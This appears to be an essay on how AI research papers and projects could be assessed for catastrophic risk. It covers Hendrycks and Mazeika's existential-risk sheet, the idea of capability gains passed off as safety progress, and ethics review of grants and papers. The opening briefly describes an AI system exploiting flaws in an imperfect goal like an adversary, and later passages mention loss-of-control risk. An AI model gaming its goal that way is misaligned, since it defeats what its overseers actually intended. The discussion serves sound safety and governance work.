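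The main argument, in the first answer, is that an AI system trying to score as highly as possible on an imperfect goal behaves like an attacker looking for flaws in it. If researchers can train a classifier to withstand attackers, they may one day be able to do the same for the component that judges how well an AI system is doing. Hendrycks and Mazeika concede that the particular limits used for altered images may be irrelevant to goals. The argument is speculative, but it goes step by step from a method to a disaster, so a sceptic can see which step to dispute. Van Erven found this kind of argument lacking in the AI Impacts survey.

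### Separating safety from capability

The second part of the form (questions 9 to 14) covers a problem that the NeurIPS checklist doesn't mention. More capable models often do better on safety tests, so a researcher can report ordinary progress in AI as progress on safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika don't count this as a clear gain, because greater capability can make a system either safer or more dangerous. They use the term "capabilities externality" for an increase in capability that is a side effect of safety work.

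They ask researchers to measure two things: how much a method improves the safety score, and how much it improves a standard measure of capability, such as accuracy in recognising images. An invented example shows how to compare them. Suppose that among existing models each extra point of accuracy goes with half a point of skill at spotting unusual inputs. Method A raises accuracy by 4 points and the safety score by 2. Method B leaves accuracy alone and also raises the safety score by 2. Subtracting what the gain in accuracy would have produced anyway gives

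- Method A: 2 − (0.5 × 4) = 0
- Method B: 2 − (0.5 × 0) = 2

Only method B has made models safer than they would have become by default. Hendrycks and Mazeika found that image models get better at spotting unusual inputs as their accuracy rises, but that some methods improve this ability separately.

By this standard, some well-known safety research is partly capability research. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that training a model on users' preferences tends to make it more capable in general, because users prefer smarter models. They also advise researchers to work on honesty and on how well a model judges its own certainty, rather than on truthfulness, because making models more truthful partly means making them more accurate. *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, which warned of "more severe" consequences from later systems, would probably get a mixed result.

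Later evidence supports this worry. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities, and found that many of the benchmarks correlate highly with both capability and training compute. A company could therefore present a more capable model as a safer one without having done anything to improve safety.

### Who used the form

Hardly anyone outside its authors' circle seems to have adopted the sheet. Two papers from 2022 include completed sheets, and Hendrycks and Mazeika co-wrote both. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* tests whether AI can answer questions from forecasting tournaments, and *How Would The Viewer Feel?* tests whether it can predict people's emotional responses to videos. NeurIPS has not added any of the sheet's 15 questions to its checklist.

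The organisers of the *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* offered $50,000 for papers that adequately explained how their work related to existential risk, provided that they engaged with existing arguments. The organisers knew of no earlier workshop at a leading machine learning conference that had explicitly discussed existential risk. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks drawn from earlier publications, lists Hendrycks and Mazeika's paper among its sources, so their list of dangers has been taken up more widely than their questions.

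One reason may be that the form was designed for safety papers. The first question is how the work aims to reduce existential risk, and there is no sensible answer for a paper on a faster training method. Questions 10 to 12 would suit almost any paper, and NeurIPS could ask them without the rest.

### Ritual answers and safety claims

Critics of impact statements expect authors to meet any requirement with stock phrases, and the completed sheets partly support this. Three of the seven (on adversarial training, moral behaviour in text games and viewers' emotions) list badly specified goals as a danger that the work directly reduces. This may be true of all three, but anyone could copy the answer.

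*How Would The Viewer Feel?* has a more serious problem. It acknowledges in its ordinary discussion of impact that predicting emotions could make persuasive media more effective, and Hendrycks and Mazeika list highly persuasive AI among the dangers that contribute to existential risk. Yet its answer to the form's question about how the work might hasten such risks mentions only possible progress in understanding video. Two people who designed the question were on the team that missed the most obvious answer, so a tired doctoral student will probably do no better.

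The form can also draw out frank answers. The forecasting team ticked the box for work that helps with general prediction and planning, and added that safety researchers should stop working on forecasting if they can't improve it without also improving general capabilities. In another sheet, Hendrycks and Mazeika admit that better detection of unusual behaviour could strengthen totalitarian governments. Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey, co-wrote the paper that this sheet assesses, so researchers can evidently do work that others value for reducing existential risk without sharing their outlook.

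A commenter on Hullman's post suggested testing whether statements do any good by letting a random half of NeurIPS papers omit them, then checking a year later whether the research in that half has had worse effects. Measuring a paper's effects after one year would be very hard, and for catastrophe it would be hopeless. But the same design could test, for example, whether authors who answer a question about catastrophic misuse are more likely to restrict access to a model. That experiment would take little effort, and conferences already run experiments on their reviewing.

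The form could also give capability research a better reputation than it deserves. A team could describe a distant scenario in which its method saves humanity and then publish a more powerful model. Questions 9 to 14 offer some protection, but authors answer them in their own words. A conference that adopted the form should therefore also require the two measurements, at least where suitable tests exist.

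Hendrycks and Mazeika reply to three related objections. Some researchers say they must advance capabilities to study long-term safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that researchers can already study many neglected safety problems, and that the rest of the field will advance capabilities anyway. Others say that a well-meaning organisation should race ahead of less careful ones. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that it could keep a large lead, or that racing would reduce risk more than putting the same resources into safety. The third objection is that safety work may create false confidence and lead companies to release models sooner. Hendrycks and Mazeika largely leave this one open, replying that many companies had no credible safety effort in 2022 but that the field should guard against false confidence later.

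### Assessing a field, a proposal or a few papers

The single-paper problem would remain even if every author answered honestly. Delegates at the 2010 nanoscience workshop favoured one assessment for a whole programme. The same approach could work for a conference's subfields, since Partnership on AI expects papers on similar techniques to share many consequences. Authors would cite their subfield's assessment, much as Hullman wanted them to cite existing critics, and add only what was different about their work. Experts as far apart as Yampolskiy and LeCun would never agree on a probability, but the assessment could include the range of estimates and list the facts that would narrow it. Somebody would have to pay for the assessments, and volunteers who already review too many papers are unlikely to want to write them.

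Another weakness is that a warning is of little use to a team that has finished its experiments. Reviewing projects before they start would address this, and university ethics boards could in principle do the reviewing. *International scope of biomedical research ethics review* (2024) covers 22 countries. Eight require such boards to consider the effects of research on society, 13 permit it, and only the United States prohibits it.

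Stanford University got around the American rule by attaching a separate review to grant money. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) describe the process in *Ethics and Society Review*. Researchers write a statement of their project's risks to society and how they will address them. A panel of academics from several disciplines then discusses the statement with them and may ask for changes. Participating programmes don't release the money until the process is complete. In the first year, 58% of the researchers who answered a survey said that the process had influenced their project's design, a far better result than anyone has reported for NeurIPS statements. The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the involvement of people affected by the research, unrepresentative data and dual use. Dual use could include weapons, but the other concerns are much like the common themes of the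 2020 NeurIPS statements, so earlier review doesn't by itself bring up catastrophe.

*Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics*, by Waeiss, Huang and colleagues, draws on five years of running this arrangement for grants from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. It urges the National Science Foundation, a major American funder, to build similar reflection into its own grants. The process has changed since 2020, partly because it was difficult to administer. Its main limitation for catastrophic risk is that it reaches only people who apply for grants. Companies train the most capable models with their own money, which a university panel cannot withhold.

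Expert review of selected papers could reach company research too, as long as the companies want to publish. Partnership on AI recommends that conferences set up a separate process to evaluate papers by risk, and points out that biosecurity and cybersecurity researchers already have procedures for publishing dangerous work. It also lists access to qualified reviewers among the problems still to solve. Some kinds of misuse already have qualified reviewers. A toxicologist, for example, can judge whether a paper on molecule design would help a poisoner more than the existing literature does, and can recommend leaving out a dataset. Papers are harder to review for loss-of-control risk, because the experts disagree about the basic danger and have no past cases to learn from. A conference could start with biology and computer security, sending every paper in a few defined categories to a specialist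 rather than relying on an ordinary reviewer to notice the problem.
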